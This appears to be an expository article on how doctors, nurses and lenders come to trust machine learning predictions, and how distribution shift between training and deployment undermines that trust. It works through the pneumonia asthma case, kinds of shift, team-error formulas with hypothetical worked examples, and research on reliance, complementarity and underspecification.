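# Human trust in machine learning predictions in medicine and finance when deployment differs from training

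## What it means to trust a model, and how deployment departs from training

A machine learning model is a computer program that fits a rule to past cases with known outcomes and then applies the rule to new cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to die, deteriorate or return soon after discharge. Banks use them to estimate which borrowers will repay, and investors use them to forecast prices. In many of these settings, a doctor, nurse, loan officer or portfolio manager still sees the prediction and decides what to do with it. Researchers who study trust in machine learning examine how willing that person is to depend on the model, and whether that willingness matches the model's actual quality.

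It is harder to judge whether to trust a model when it is used on cases that differ from those its developers used for training and testing. Statisticians call any such difference *distribution shift*. Cases that resemble the training data are *in-distribution*, and others are *out-of-distribution*. A model can be accurate on in-distribution cases and poor on the rest, while its output looks the same to the user.

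### A pneumonia model with a good test score

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to estimate each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that a hospital could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

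The project's researchers also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than others. This goes against medical sense, but it matched the data. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than the rest. Caruana (2017) later noted that they also tend to seek care sooner.

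Suppose a triage nurse had used the neural network, which had very probably picked up the same pattern. The data support an estimate of P(death | the patient's features, the care such patients usually received), but the nurse needs P(death | the patient's features, sent home). The two probabilities may be close for many patients, but they are far apart for asthmatics. Their estimated risk is low because of the care that a nurse relying on the estimate would withhold.

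The test score does not reveal this problem. The test patients came from the same data and had received the same kind of care, so those with asthma also died less often, and low risk estimates for them counted as correct. Correcting the asthma rule would probably have lowered the model's score slightly.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. It contained the same asthma error, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They also knew how to fix that error in the networks, but they worried that the networks might contain similar errors nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive care and so look safe to send home.

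Caruana and colleagues later found some support for that worry. They fitted a modern readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843, and reproduced the asthma pattern. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original study had not recognised. They suspected that early or aggressive care explained these patterns too, but had not confirmed it.

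Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired version is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they will actually receive, which is what the data show.

### Several meanings of trust

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of trust in a model. One is confidence that the model will predict accurately. Under that definition, Lipton observed, high enough accuracy would be sufficient for trust, and the pneumonia network would have been fit for clinical use. Trust can also be subjective, in that people may feel more comfortable with a model they understand, even when understanding it serves no obvious purpose.

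A more demanding sense of trust applies when the training objective differs from the real one. Trust then means confidence that the model will do well at the real task in the real setting. The pneumonia network could be trusted to predict deaths under usual care, but not to guide admission decisions. Lipton's remaining sense of trust is willingness to give up control to the model. This depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many, since handing over control adds no errors if the model errs only where a person would have erred too.

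*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably after deployment. A doctor treating a patient has to decide whether to trust a particular prediction, whereas a committee deciding whether the hospital should adopt the software has to judge the model as a whole.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how a good accuracy score can be misleading. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held out of training. An explanation of a single prediction revealed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. They also cite a dataset in which the patient's identification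 number was strongly correlated with the outcome in both the training and validation data. A model that relied on this number could score well in validation but fail to predict outcomes for new patients.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary for trust in models comes from older research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and industrial plant. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that work and defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is what the person does with the output. Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the person's intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. A nurse may trust a risk score but ignore it because the ward is too busy, while a loan officer may distrust a credit score but follow it because overruling it takes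 an hour of paperwork. An experiment that counts how often people follow a model therefore measures reliance, and any conclusion about trust needs a further argument.

Trustworthiness is a property of the model. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated expectation about what the model will do, if it is capable of meeting that contract. Trust also requires risk. In their lending example, a loan officer who uses an automated credit score trusts it only if a loss from the applicant defaulting seems both possible and unwelcome to the officer. The contract also covers the context of use. A medical classifier may meet it for samples that resemble the training set but not for samples with rare features, although the contract looks the same to the user in both cases.

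Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look polished. The tool may be excellent, since a well-funded company can afford both good design and good modelling, but the doctor would still trust it if someone quietly made its predictions worse. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it before and after changing the model's quality. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

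Distribution shift amounts to the same manipulation, done by accident. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust, which matches the model's quality, may not be warranted. The doctor with the polished tool trusts it the right amount but for the wrong reason, so that trust will not fall when the patients change.

*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust and how well the model performs in the conditions at hand. It differs from *probability calibration*, the match between a model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Lee and See added two refinements that matter when conditions shift. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust separates better automation from worse. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, including changes that come from a new context.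 A clinician whose trust is right on average but low in temporal specificity will do well until the setting changes. Lee and See also sorted the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A shift puts the performance record out of date first, and users usually know that record better than they know the process or purpose.

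Reliance is easier to score than trust. For each prediction, the person follows it or overrules it, and the model is right or wrong.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows the prediction** | Appropriate reliance | Overtrust |
| **The person overrules the prediction** | Undertrust | Appropriate reliance |

Automation researchers call the harmful kinds of reliance *misuse* (relying on a machine when one should not) and *disuse* (rejecting a capable machine). In the table, "overtrust" and "undertrust" describe behaviour, although they sound like attitudes.

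A hypothetical example shows why the four cells matter. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right. An ideal user follows those 90 predictions and overrules the other 10, so agreement with the model is 90%. Agreement is also 90% for a careless user who overrules 10 correct predictions and follows the rest, including the 10 wrong ones. Now suppose a user follows every prediction, and a shift cuts the model's accuracy from 90 to 70 cases in 100. Agreement stays at 100%, but cases of overtrust triple from 10 to 30 even though the user's habits haven't changed.

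Filling in the table requires knowing the truth about each case, and in practice some of it remains unknown. A bank does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hospital does not find out whether an admitted patient would have survived at home.

### Kinds of shift

A model predicts an outcome y from inputs x, and the joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs. This distribution factors as P(x) P(y | x) or, equivalently, as P(y) P(x | y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

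In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), stays the same. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant "not measured" or "assumed normal", and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered each pulse as measured, most of its patients would fall in a range where the model had no data, even though a pulse of 80 is no more dangerous there than at any other hospital. Similarly, a bank with a model built on salaried borrowers might begin lending to the self-employed. Income and debt may predict default equally well in both groups, but the model's estimates for irregular incomes would rest on very few cases. Covariate shift can lower or raise accuracy, depending on whether the model predicts poorly or well for the inputs that become more common.

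*Label shift* is a change in P(y), how common each outcome is, while P(x | y) stays fixed. For example, a disease may become rarer while the people who have it look the same. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A flag is right 79% of the time in a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, but only 22% of the time in a general practice where 3% have it. In lending, suppose a model flags 60% of the borrowers who will default and 10% of those who will repay. If a recession doubles the default rate from 4% to 8%, the share of flagged borrowers who default rises from 20% to 34%. The AUC stays the same in both examples because it depends only on how the model ranks the sick against the healthy, or defaulters against repayers. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) changes too, but only through the base rate, so an analyst who knows the new rate can correct for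 it.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), the probability of outcome y given inputs x. A new drug might halve deaths among patients with a given set of laboratory results, and a model trained before the drug was introduced would then overstate their risk. When interest rates rise, so do payments on variable-rate loans, which makes a borrower with the same income and debts more likely to default. A model trained when rates were low would understate that risk.

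*A model's own use* can also cause shift. In the asthma case, the low estimates would have led staff to withdraw the care that made the estimates true. Lipton gives a financial example. FICO built credit scores from factors such as the age of a person's accounts, late payments and the debt ratio. Applicants can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises their score but not their ability to repay. If enough applicants do this, a given debt ratio no longer indicates the same risk as in the training data. This has the form of concept shift, but it starts only when people respond to the model, so data from before deployment cannot contain it.

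Real deployments mix these kinds of departure. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of microcredit (small loans in developing countries) that pooled randomised trials from seven countries, including Mexico, Mongolia, Bosnia and the Philippines, to inform lending elsewhere. Pooling the trials gives more hope that the results generalise than any single trial would, but it still assumes that the seven cover the variety of places where policymakers might lend. Even if they do, results from past trials are being applied to future loans.

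### Why a random split cannot reveal shift

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle the available cases, train on one part and test on the other. Caruana and colleagues reused such a split for pneumonia, with 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Shuffling makes the two parts alike except for chance, so a gap between training error and test error shows that the model has overfitted, or memorised accidents in the training cases. The test error estimates the model's average error under P_train, the distribution that produced the data, but users will face its average error under P_deploy, the distribution of cases in deployment. Neither part of the data contains any information about how P_deploy differs. A larger test set only makes the estimate for P_train more precise, and that is the wrong quantity if the two distributions differ.

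This applies to each kind of shift. A random test set for the pneumonia model has the same gap in pulse values between 40 and 120 as the training data, the same death rate, the same drugs and the same practice of treating asthmatics in intensive care.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust that comes from test results *extrinsic*. The user is then trusting the evaluation, and that trust is justified only if the data represent their source accurately, shift over time is negligible, and the measure of success matches the contract. A random split assumes there is no shift and cannot check that condition.

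Splitting the data by date is somewhat better, because it can catch drift between the training and test years. Caruana and colleagues did this for a second model, which predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. They trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 patients from 2013. Such a test gives little evidence of how the model would perform at another hospital, and none of what happens after doctors begin to act on its predictions.

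### Whether trust requires understanding

Held-out accuracy does not measure the effects of shift, so many researchers turn to *interpretability*, the ability to see how a model arrives at its predictions. The 1990s pneumonia team accepted lower accuracy to get it. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to discredit a classifier that had scored 94%. Jacovi and colleagues describe *intrinsic* trust, which a user gains by understanding the model's actual reasoning and finding that it agrees with prior ideas of sound reasoning. Both conditions are required. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree, but gains no intrinsic trust from reading it without some idea of how an expert should reason about the task.

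Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. In this account, evaluating trust means estimating the probability that a model will succeed on a contract, given evidence about its behaviour. The contract specifies the tasks, the data distribution and the standard for success. Anyone who can run the model on any data can gather this evidence directly, so they don't need access to its inner workings. Doctors already trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. For complex systems, access to the inner workings is also not enough on its own. Programmers test their code as well as reading it, and medicine requires drug trials however persuasive the theory behind a drug.

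This argument has a weakness when deployment differs from training, because judging a model's predictions requires known outcomes. If the inputs or the base rate differ between two hospitals, the second hospital can test the model on its own past patients, whose outcomes it has on file. Looking inside the model would add little in that case. Shen recommends this kind of local evidence, and notes that developers of early deep learning models in medicine wrongly took good results at one hospital as proof that a model would work at another.

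Concept shift is harder, because outcomes from the changed world do not exist until the change happens. When using the model causes the shift, the outcomes appear only if staff follow its predictions. To learn how asthmatics fare at home, a hospital would have to send them home, and Caruana and colleagues point out that altering patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. Shen allows for contracts with no accessible data, where the user has to infer behaviour from substitutes. This weakens the claim that free access to a black box is sufficient. Such access provides all the behavioural evidence anyone can get before deployment, but that may still be too little to justify trust.

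The claim that interpretability is not necessary is easier to defend. A suspicious doctor could enter the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and watch the predicted risk fall without seeing inside the model. But the doctor would first have to think of asthma. With 46 features and many combinations, the pneumonia team feared patterns that nobody would think to test, and a readable model makes those patterns visible. Shen concedes that interpretability needs less data, helps when people have not yet defined their goals precisely, and is especially useful for exposing failures.

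Reading a model before deploying it in changed conditions is a good way to find suspect patterns, but it does not reliably show that none remain. Caruana and colleagues could see that a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, but they could only suspect why. Shen also cites experiments in which people relied too much on transparent models and were worse at correcting the models' mistakes.

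### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Most of the research assumes that people should match their trust to the model's quality. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to this as a general aim. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog with a storm on the way, and a decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct and the hiker was right to believe it, but neither fact establishes whether the decision was good.

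Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration assumes a known right answer, a stable measure of the model's quality, and a fixed set of goals and options. Decision theorists call problems that meet these conditions *small-world* problems. In *large-world* problems, people cannot list the possible states and consequences in advance. Benk and Sokol criticize researchers for applying calibration to medical diagnosis and investment without checking whether its assumptions hold. People can also handle uncertainty without following a machine's advice, by adopting a rule, keeping to a routine or proceeding in small steps.

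Benk and Sokol consider the reply that Guo and colleagues have formalized reliance using statistical decision theory, comparing users with an optimal benchmark. This approach assumes known payoffs and rational updating, and Benk and Sokol answer that it works only when someone has already settled what the decision is about.

A better reply starts from a narrower aim. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, treat calibrated trust as a safety requirement for medical tools, because patients can be harmed both when users take a model as authoritative and when they discount a useful signal. Their standard is the system's capability under the conditions that users actually meet. On this view, only one component of the decision needs to have a right answer, such as whether a lesion is a melanoma or whether a borrower defaults. A doctor with excellent judgement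 about goals and options will still do harm by depending on a wrong prediction. Benk and Sokol leave room for this, since they object to calibration only as an all-purpose framework and accept it for well-defined problems.

Their criticism still applies when the recorded outcome differs from what the decision-maker needs to know. A triage nurse whose trust perfectly matched the pneumonia network's test accuracy would have sent asthmatics home. Calibration helps only if trust is matched to the model's performance on the nurse's own task, and shift can change that performance without anyone noticing.

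Trust is also hard to measure. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 members of the British public to rate 15 skin-lesion predictions each, scoring their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Participants could barely distinguish between the three. They were laypeople in an online study, and dermatologists might separate the ideas more clearly. But when people have no training in the task, their questionnaire answers about trust may reflect little more than their guesses about accuracy.

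## A formal account of why the location of errors matters

Lipton observed that handing control to a model does not worsen expected results if the model errs only where people also err. If it makes mistakes on cases that people get right, keeping human supervision may always be an advantage. A hospital or bank cannot determine which situation it is in from overall accuracy alone, but a short formula shows what it would need to know.

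### Team error as a sum over types of case

Sort the cases into types that the user can tell apart, such as routine and atypical patients, or salaried and self-employed borrowers. For each type r, let p(r) be its share of all cases, a(r) the rate at which the person accepts the model's prediction, m(r) the model's error rate, and h(r) the person's error rate when deciding alone. Then

Team error = Σ p(r) [ a(r) m(r) + (1 − a(r)) h(r) ]

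where Σ means adding up over all types. On accepted cases the team makes the model's errors, and on the rest it makes the person's.

Lipton's claim follows directly. Accepting every prediction means setting a(r) to 1 for every type, so the overall error rate is the model's own. If m(r) is at most h(r) for every type, this rate cannot exceed the person's, whatever the mix of cases. If m(r) is higher than h(r) for some type, the person can lower the overall error rate by deciding those cases without the model, but only if the person knows which cases they are.

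Within a single type, the team's error rate is a weighted average of m(r) and h(r), so it never falls below the smaller of the two. *Complementary performance*, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone, must therefore come from accepting predictions in some types and overruling them in others. The user needs some idea of the model's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. (Whether people learn such boundaries is a matter for experiment.)

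The formula assumes that, within a type of case, whether the user accepts a prediction does not depend on whether the model or the user would be right about that particular case. Suppose a model errs on 46% of atypical patients, and a clinician accepts its predictions for 100 of them. If the clinician's choices are unrelated to which predictions are right, about 46 of the accepted predictions will be wrong. If something in the scans leads the clinician to reject many of the wrong predictions, perhaps only 20 of the accepted ones will be wrong, and the formula will overstate the error. One fix is to include the clue in the definition of the type, so that "atypical with an odd shadow" becomes a separate type. In general, the types should separate any cases that the user can tell apart.

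### A worked example

Consider 1,000 hypothetical patients, 800 routine and 200 atypical. A hospital can choose between two models to support a clinician.

| | Errors on 800 routine patients | Errors on 200 atypical patients | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician alone** | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 140 |
| **Model A alone** | 32 (4%) | 48 (24%) | 80 |
| **Model B alone** | 8 (1%) | 92 (46%) | 100 |
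| **B for routine patients, clinician for the rest** | 8 | 60 | 68 |

Model A is more accurate than model B overall, and more accurate than the clinician on both routine and atypical patients. The clinician therefore does best with A by accepting all its predictions, which results in 80 errors. Model B is little better than chance on atypical patients but almost always right on routine ones. A clinician who accepts B's predictions only for routine patients makes 68 errors, fewer than with A.

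This advantage depends on how often the clinician accepts B's predictions for atypical patients. Each acceptance adds 0.16 expected errors (46% minus 30%). If the clinician accepts B's predictions for more than 37.5% of these patients, total expected errors exceed 80 and A becomes the better choice.

Trust earned on easy cases could well spread that far. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) sets the chance that a person relies on a model equal to the rate at which the two agree on easy cases. Its proof assumes that, given the true answer, the person's errors are independent of the model's. This is plausible when a person's mistakes on easy cases are rare slips. On those assumptions, with two possible answers, the clinician would rely on B 89% of the time and on A 87%. If the clinician relied on them at those rates for every patient, B would lead to 104 errors and A to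 88.

The ranking can also reverse when some errors do more harm than others. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy, and a bank usually loses more on a defaulted loan than on a good borrower it turned away. To account for this, we can replace m(r) and h(r) with expected losses, calculated by multiplying the rate of each kind of mistake by the harm it does and adding the results. The expected loss when the person decides alone also includes their time. Accepting the model's prediction is then best wherever its expected loss is lower, even if its error rate is higher. In the example, A makes 48 errors on atypical patients, while B with the clinician makes 60. A is the better choice again if an error on an atypical patient does more than twice the harm of an error on a routine one.

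### What each kind of shift does to learned trust

Now suppose the hospital's patient population changes so that half of its patients are atypical. Later, B's error rate on routine patients also rises from 1% to 15%, perhaps because a new treatment has changed what the test results mean. The other error rates stay the same.

| Errors per 1,000 patients | 20% atypical | 50% atypical | 50% atypical, and B errs on 15% of routine patients |
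|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician alone** | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| **A for everyone** | 80 | 140 | 140 |
| **B for everyone** | 100 | 235 | 305 |
| **B for routine patients, clinician for the rest** | 68 | 155 | 225 |

The first change is covariate shift, which alters p(r) but not the error rates within each type of patient. The clinician's habit of accepting B only for routine patients remains the best way to use B, and it still beats working alone. However, the clinician's general impression of B is out of date, since its overall accuracy has fallen from 90% to 76.5%. The hospital's choice of model is also out of date, because A outperforms the combination of B and the clinician once atypical patients exceed a third of the total.

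A person who has learned where a model errs is therefore better protected against covariate shift than one who has learned only how often it errs. Using a model that outperforms the person on every type of case also protects against this shift. Model A outperforms the clinician however the mix of patients changes, whereas model B, if used for everyone, does worse than the clinician once more than 36% of patients are atypical.

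Concept shift can change m(r) itself, which makes the clinician's learned habit wrong. The clinician still accepts B's predictions for routine patients, but B now errs on 15% of them, while the clinician would err on 10%. Together they make 225 errors, compared with 200 for the clinician without a model. Paying careful attention to B's old error boundary does not prevent these errors and may do harm, because the clinician has learned not to check B's predictions for routine patients.

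Real cases are harder to separate. If "routine" patients come to include more elderly people, and B does worse on the elderly, m(r) for routine patients rises under covariate shift alone. Label shift can have the same effect. A model that misses 30% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones has an error rate of 7.5% when 10% of patients are sick and 12.5% when 30% are. A clinician who errs on 10% of patients in both cases should accept the model's predictions in the first and overrule them in the second, even though the model's error rates among sick patients and among healthy patients have not changed.

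After a shift, people often do not know the new error rates. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who can compare a model's forecasts with their own but does not know how closely the model's forecasts track the truth. If the person knew this, they could benefit from any information in the model's output that their own forecast lacked. Without that knowledge, they need a way of using the model that, under every possibility they consider plausible, improves on ignoring it.

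In their main mathematical model, such a method exists if the model's forecasts have at least a minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the person can still be sure of a gain only if the model is good enough, and the person's own forecast noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. Byun and Wilder compared people with large language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to consider factors that others may have missed weakened the correlations but did not consistently remove them.

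This complicates Lipton's condition. If a model errs on the same cases as the person, handing over control is safe, but consulting the model adds little. If it errs on different cases, consulting it can help more, but accepting its predictions when they are wrong can also do more harm.

### The most accurate model and the best teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that the usual training goal, making a model as accurate as possible on its own, is the wrong one when a person will decide some of the cases. In their setup, a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. The person either accepts the prediction or solves the case alone, which deducts a further λ points for time and effort.

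Suppose the model gives its prediction a probability q of being correct, and the person would be right with probability s. Accepting earns q − β(1 − q) on average, and solving earns s − β(1 − s) − λ. Accepting is therefore at least as good when q is at least s − λ/(1 + β). For a person who never errs, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. If the penalty for a mistake is five times as large, the threshold rises to about 92%.

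The person ignores predictions below the threshold, so the model's accuracy on those cases does not help the team. A model that is less accurate on those cases but more accurate above the threshold can be more useful to the team, as B was to a clinician who knew when to use it.

Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's expected score under these assumptions. They simulated the user, so the results do not show how real people would respond. On hospital records used to predict deaths, a linear model's accuracy fell slightly, from 0.881 to 0.877, while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the team's realised score, which counts only whether each decision was right, fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The expected score depends on the probability the model gave the true outcome, so a model can raise it by becoming more confident without getting any more cases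 right.

With this training method, the realised score fell for both kinds of model tested on all four real datasets, which covered two credit problems, hospital deaths and reoffending. On one credit dataset, the retrained model's confidence was so low throughout that the person had to make every decision. The original model's realised score was 0.575, above the 0.5 for a person alone, but its expected score was only 0.487, which made leaving every decision to the person look sensible. A search through simple two-feature models found some with slightly higher realised scores for hospital deaths and reoffending, but not for credit. Realised scores rose clearly on a synthetic dataset built to illustrate the idea. The argument that accuracy is the wrong target is sound, but these experiments give little evidence that this training method would help a hospital or lender.

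The setup also relies on the model's confidence scores, which may be wrong after a shift. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting confident predictions without further thought can be dangerous in practice, because the model may fail in unexpected ways when the data change.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that even when a person and a model both give well-calibrated probabilities, any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. The result applies, for example, to following whoever is more confident. Having one party catch the other's obvious errors does offer a guarantee, but it requires knowing something about the cases beyond the two probabilities.

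### Wrong reliance and poor discrimination

When a person and a model together do worse than they could, the person may be accepting too many or too few predictions, or accepting about the right number but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the model, because when the two agree, we can't tell whose judgement the person followed.

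They then compare four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of always following the model and always following the person.
- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two recommendations using all the information available in each case.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best possible score at the person's actual reliance level.
- The *behavioural score* is what the person actually achieved.

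*Reliance loss* is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and *discrimination loss* is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the behavioural score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the distance from baseline to benchmark, which is the most that combining human and model could gain.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and model B and the clinician err independently within each type of patient. Before the shift, they disagree about 183 of the 1,000 patients, 86 of them routine and 97 atypical. If patient type is the only guide to which of them is right, the ideal clinician follows B for the 86 routine patients and keeps their own answer for the 97 atypical ones. The reliance level is then 47% (86 of 183 disagreements), and the team makes 68 errors.

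A clinician who always follows B makes 100 errors, and the whole gap is reliance loss. A second clinician follows B in 47% of disagreements, which is the ideal reliance level, but chooses them at random. This clinician makes 121 errors, and the whole gap is discrimination loss. Telling the second clinician to trust B more or less would not address the random choices. The ideal level also depends on the mix of patients. When half are atypical, it falls to 18%, although the right choice for each type of patient has not changed.

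Guo and colleagues reanalysed an online experiment, also led by Bansal, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. People and model together did better than either alone, but explaining the model's answers brought no significant further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the model too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it more than an ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from misjudging which of the model's answers to accept. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people tell the model's likely successes from its likely failures, rather than raise or lower their trust overall.

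The size of that loss is less certain than its source, because almost every question was unique. An ideal decision-maker fitted to the experimental data therefore has something close to hindsight, which makes real people look worse by comparison. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases.

A person may also combine the model's evidence with their own instead of choosing between two answers. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe this as a weighted sum of two bodies of evidence, which may overlap. For example, if a radiologist and a model both use the same shadow on an X-ray, a radiologist who treats the model's prediction as independent counts that shadow twice.

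As a result, a model can make a team less accurate than the person alone, and over some range a more capable model lowers the team's accuracy further. In their equations, a person who is right 76% of the time alone is right only about 75% of the time after giving full weight to a model that has a third of the person's evidence and nothing new. Some undertrust reduces this harm. Kong and colleagues link the weight a person gives the model to reliance loss, and awareness of the overlap in evidence to discrimination loss. A shift that changes the overlap would change the best level of trust, even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

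Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, drop the assumption that acceptance within a type is unrelated to correctness. Suppose the final decision always matches either the person's or the model's answer. The team is then more accurate than either member alone exactly when, across all their disagreements, people who keep their own answer are right more often than wrong, and so are people who switch to the model's.

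Campagner and colleagues tested this on seven clinical datasets, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and then made a final decision. In three, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the model's. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who stuck to their own answer were wrong more often than right. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that the clinicians trusted the model too little and overruled it too often. In the knee scan study, clinicians kept a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times, and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 21 times. The other three of these four datasets show the same pattern.

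Clinicians working with a model can also be more accurate than either alone, even if they reject most of the correct advice that contradicts them. In a study of ulcerative colitis, clinicians whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it 174 times. Overall, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 83% to 84% after advice, compared with 80% for the model. They gained because they rejected most of the wrong advice and started out more accurate than the model.

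### Equal test scores, different errors

A test score gives only the model's total error, Σ p(r) m(r), which many sets of error rates can produce. Model A made 80 errors, with error rates of 4% on routine patients and 24% on atypical ones. A model C with rates of 5% and 20% would also make 80, as would a model D with 2% and 32%. When half the patients are atypical, C makes 125 errors, A makes 140 and D makes 170. The clinician should also treat the three models differently, because D is worse than the clinician on atypical patients, while A and C are better.

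In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Which of these models it produces is more or less arbitrary. They found this problem in many practical systems. The pneumonia model's asthma rule is a different case, because it matched a real pattern in the data and any model that fitted the data well enough would tend to learn it. With underspecification, the same data and procedure may produce a model that still works when deployment differs from training, or one that does not.

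D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The models differed only in the random numbers used to initialize the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models had almost identical probability calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could not have used the standard test to tell which of the two models it was getting.

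The researchers found the same in models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Fifteen models had similar test scores, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that rewards finding true cases without too many false alarms. They then changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. These details reflect hospital routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys, so a model that relied on physiology should have given much the same predictions. Instead, performance fell and the models' scores spread out. Two models that differed only in their random starting point each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

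Equally accurate models can disagree even without a shift. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained a group of 50 models for each combination of medical imaging task and network design, varying only the random starting point of the final layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which models in a group disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one blood cell group to 50% for one breast ultrasound group. Models in some groups may really differ in quality, since accuracy varied by up to 16% in one ultrasound group, though the tests could not rule out chance as the cause.

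Retraining can therefore make users' trust out of date even if neither the patients nor the test score has changed. If a supplier replaced A with D, the hospital would see the same 80 errors in testing, but a clinician who had learned to accept every prediction would now be wrong to do so for atypical patients.

### Objections to complementary performance as a standard

Many researchers treat complementary performance as the goal of combining people and models. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise four objections to using it as the sole standard. They argue that it lacks a clear theoretical basis, because the usual explanation, that people and models have different information and abilities, does not specify how to combine their judgements. It can also be measured only once the true outcomes are known, so a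 doctor cannot use it to decide whether to accept the prediction on the screen. It is relative, so a team that performs poorly can still meet it if each member performs worse alone. Finally, it ignores the size of the gain and what it takes to achieve it.

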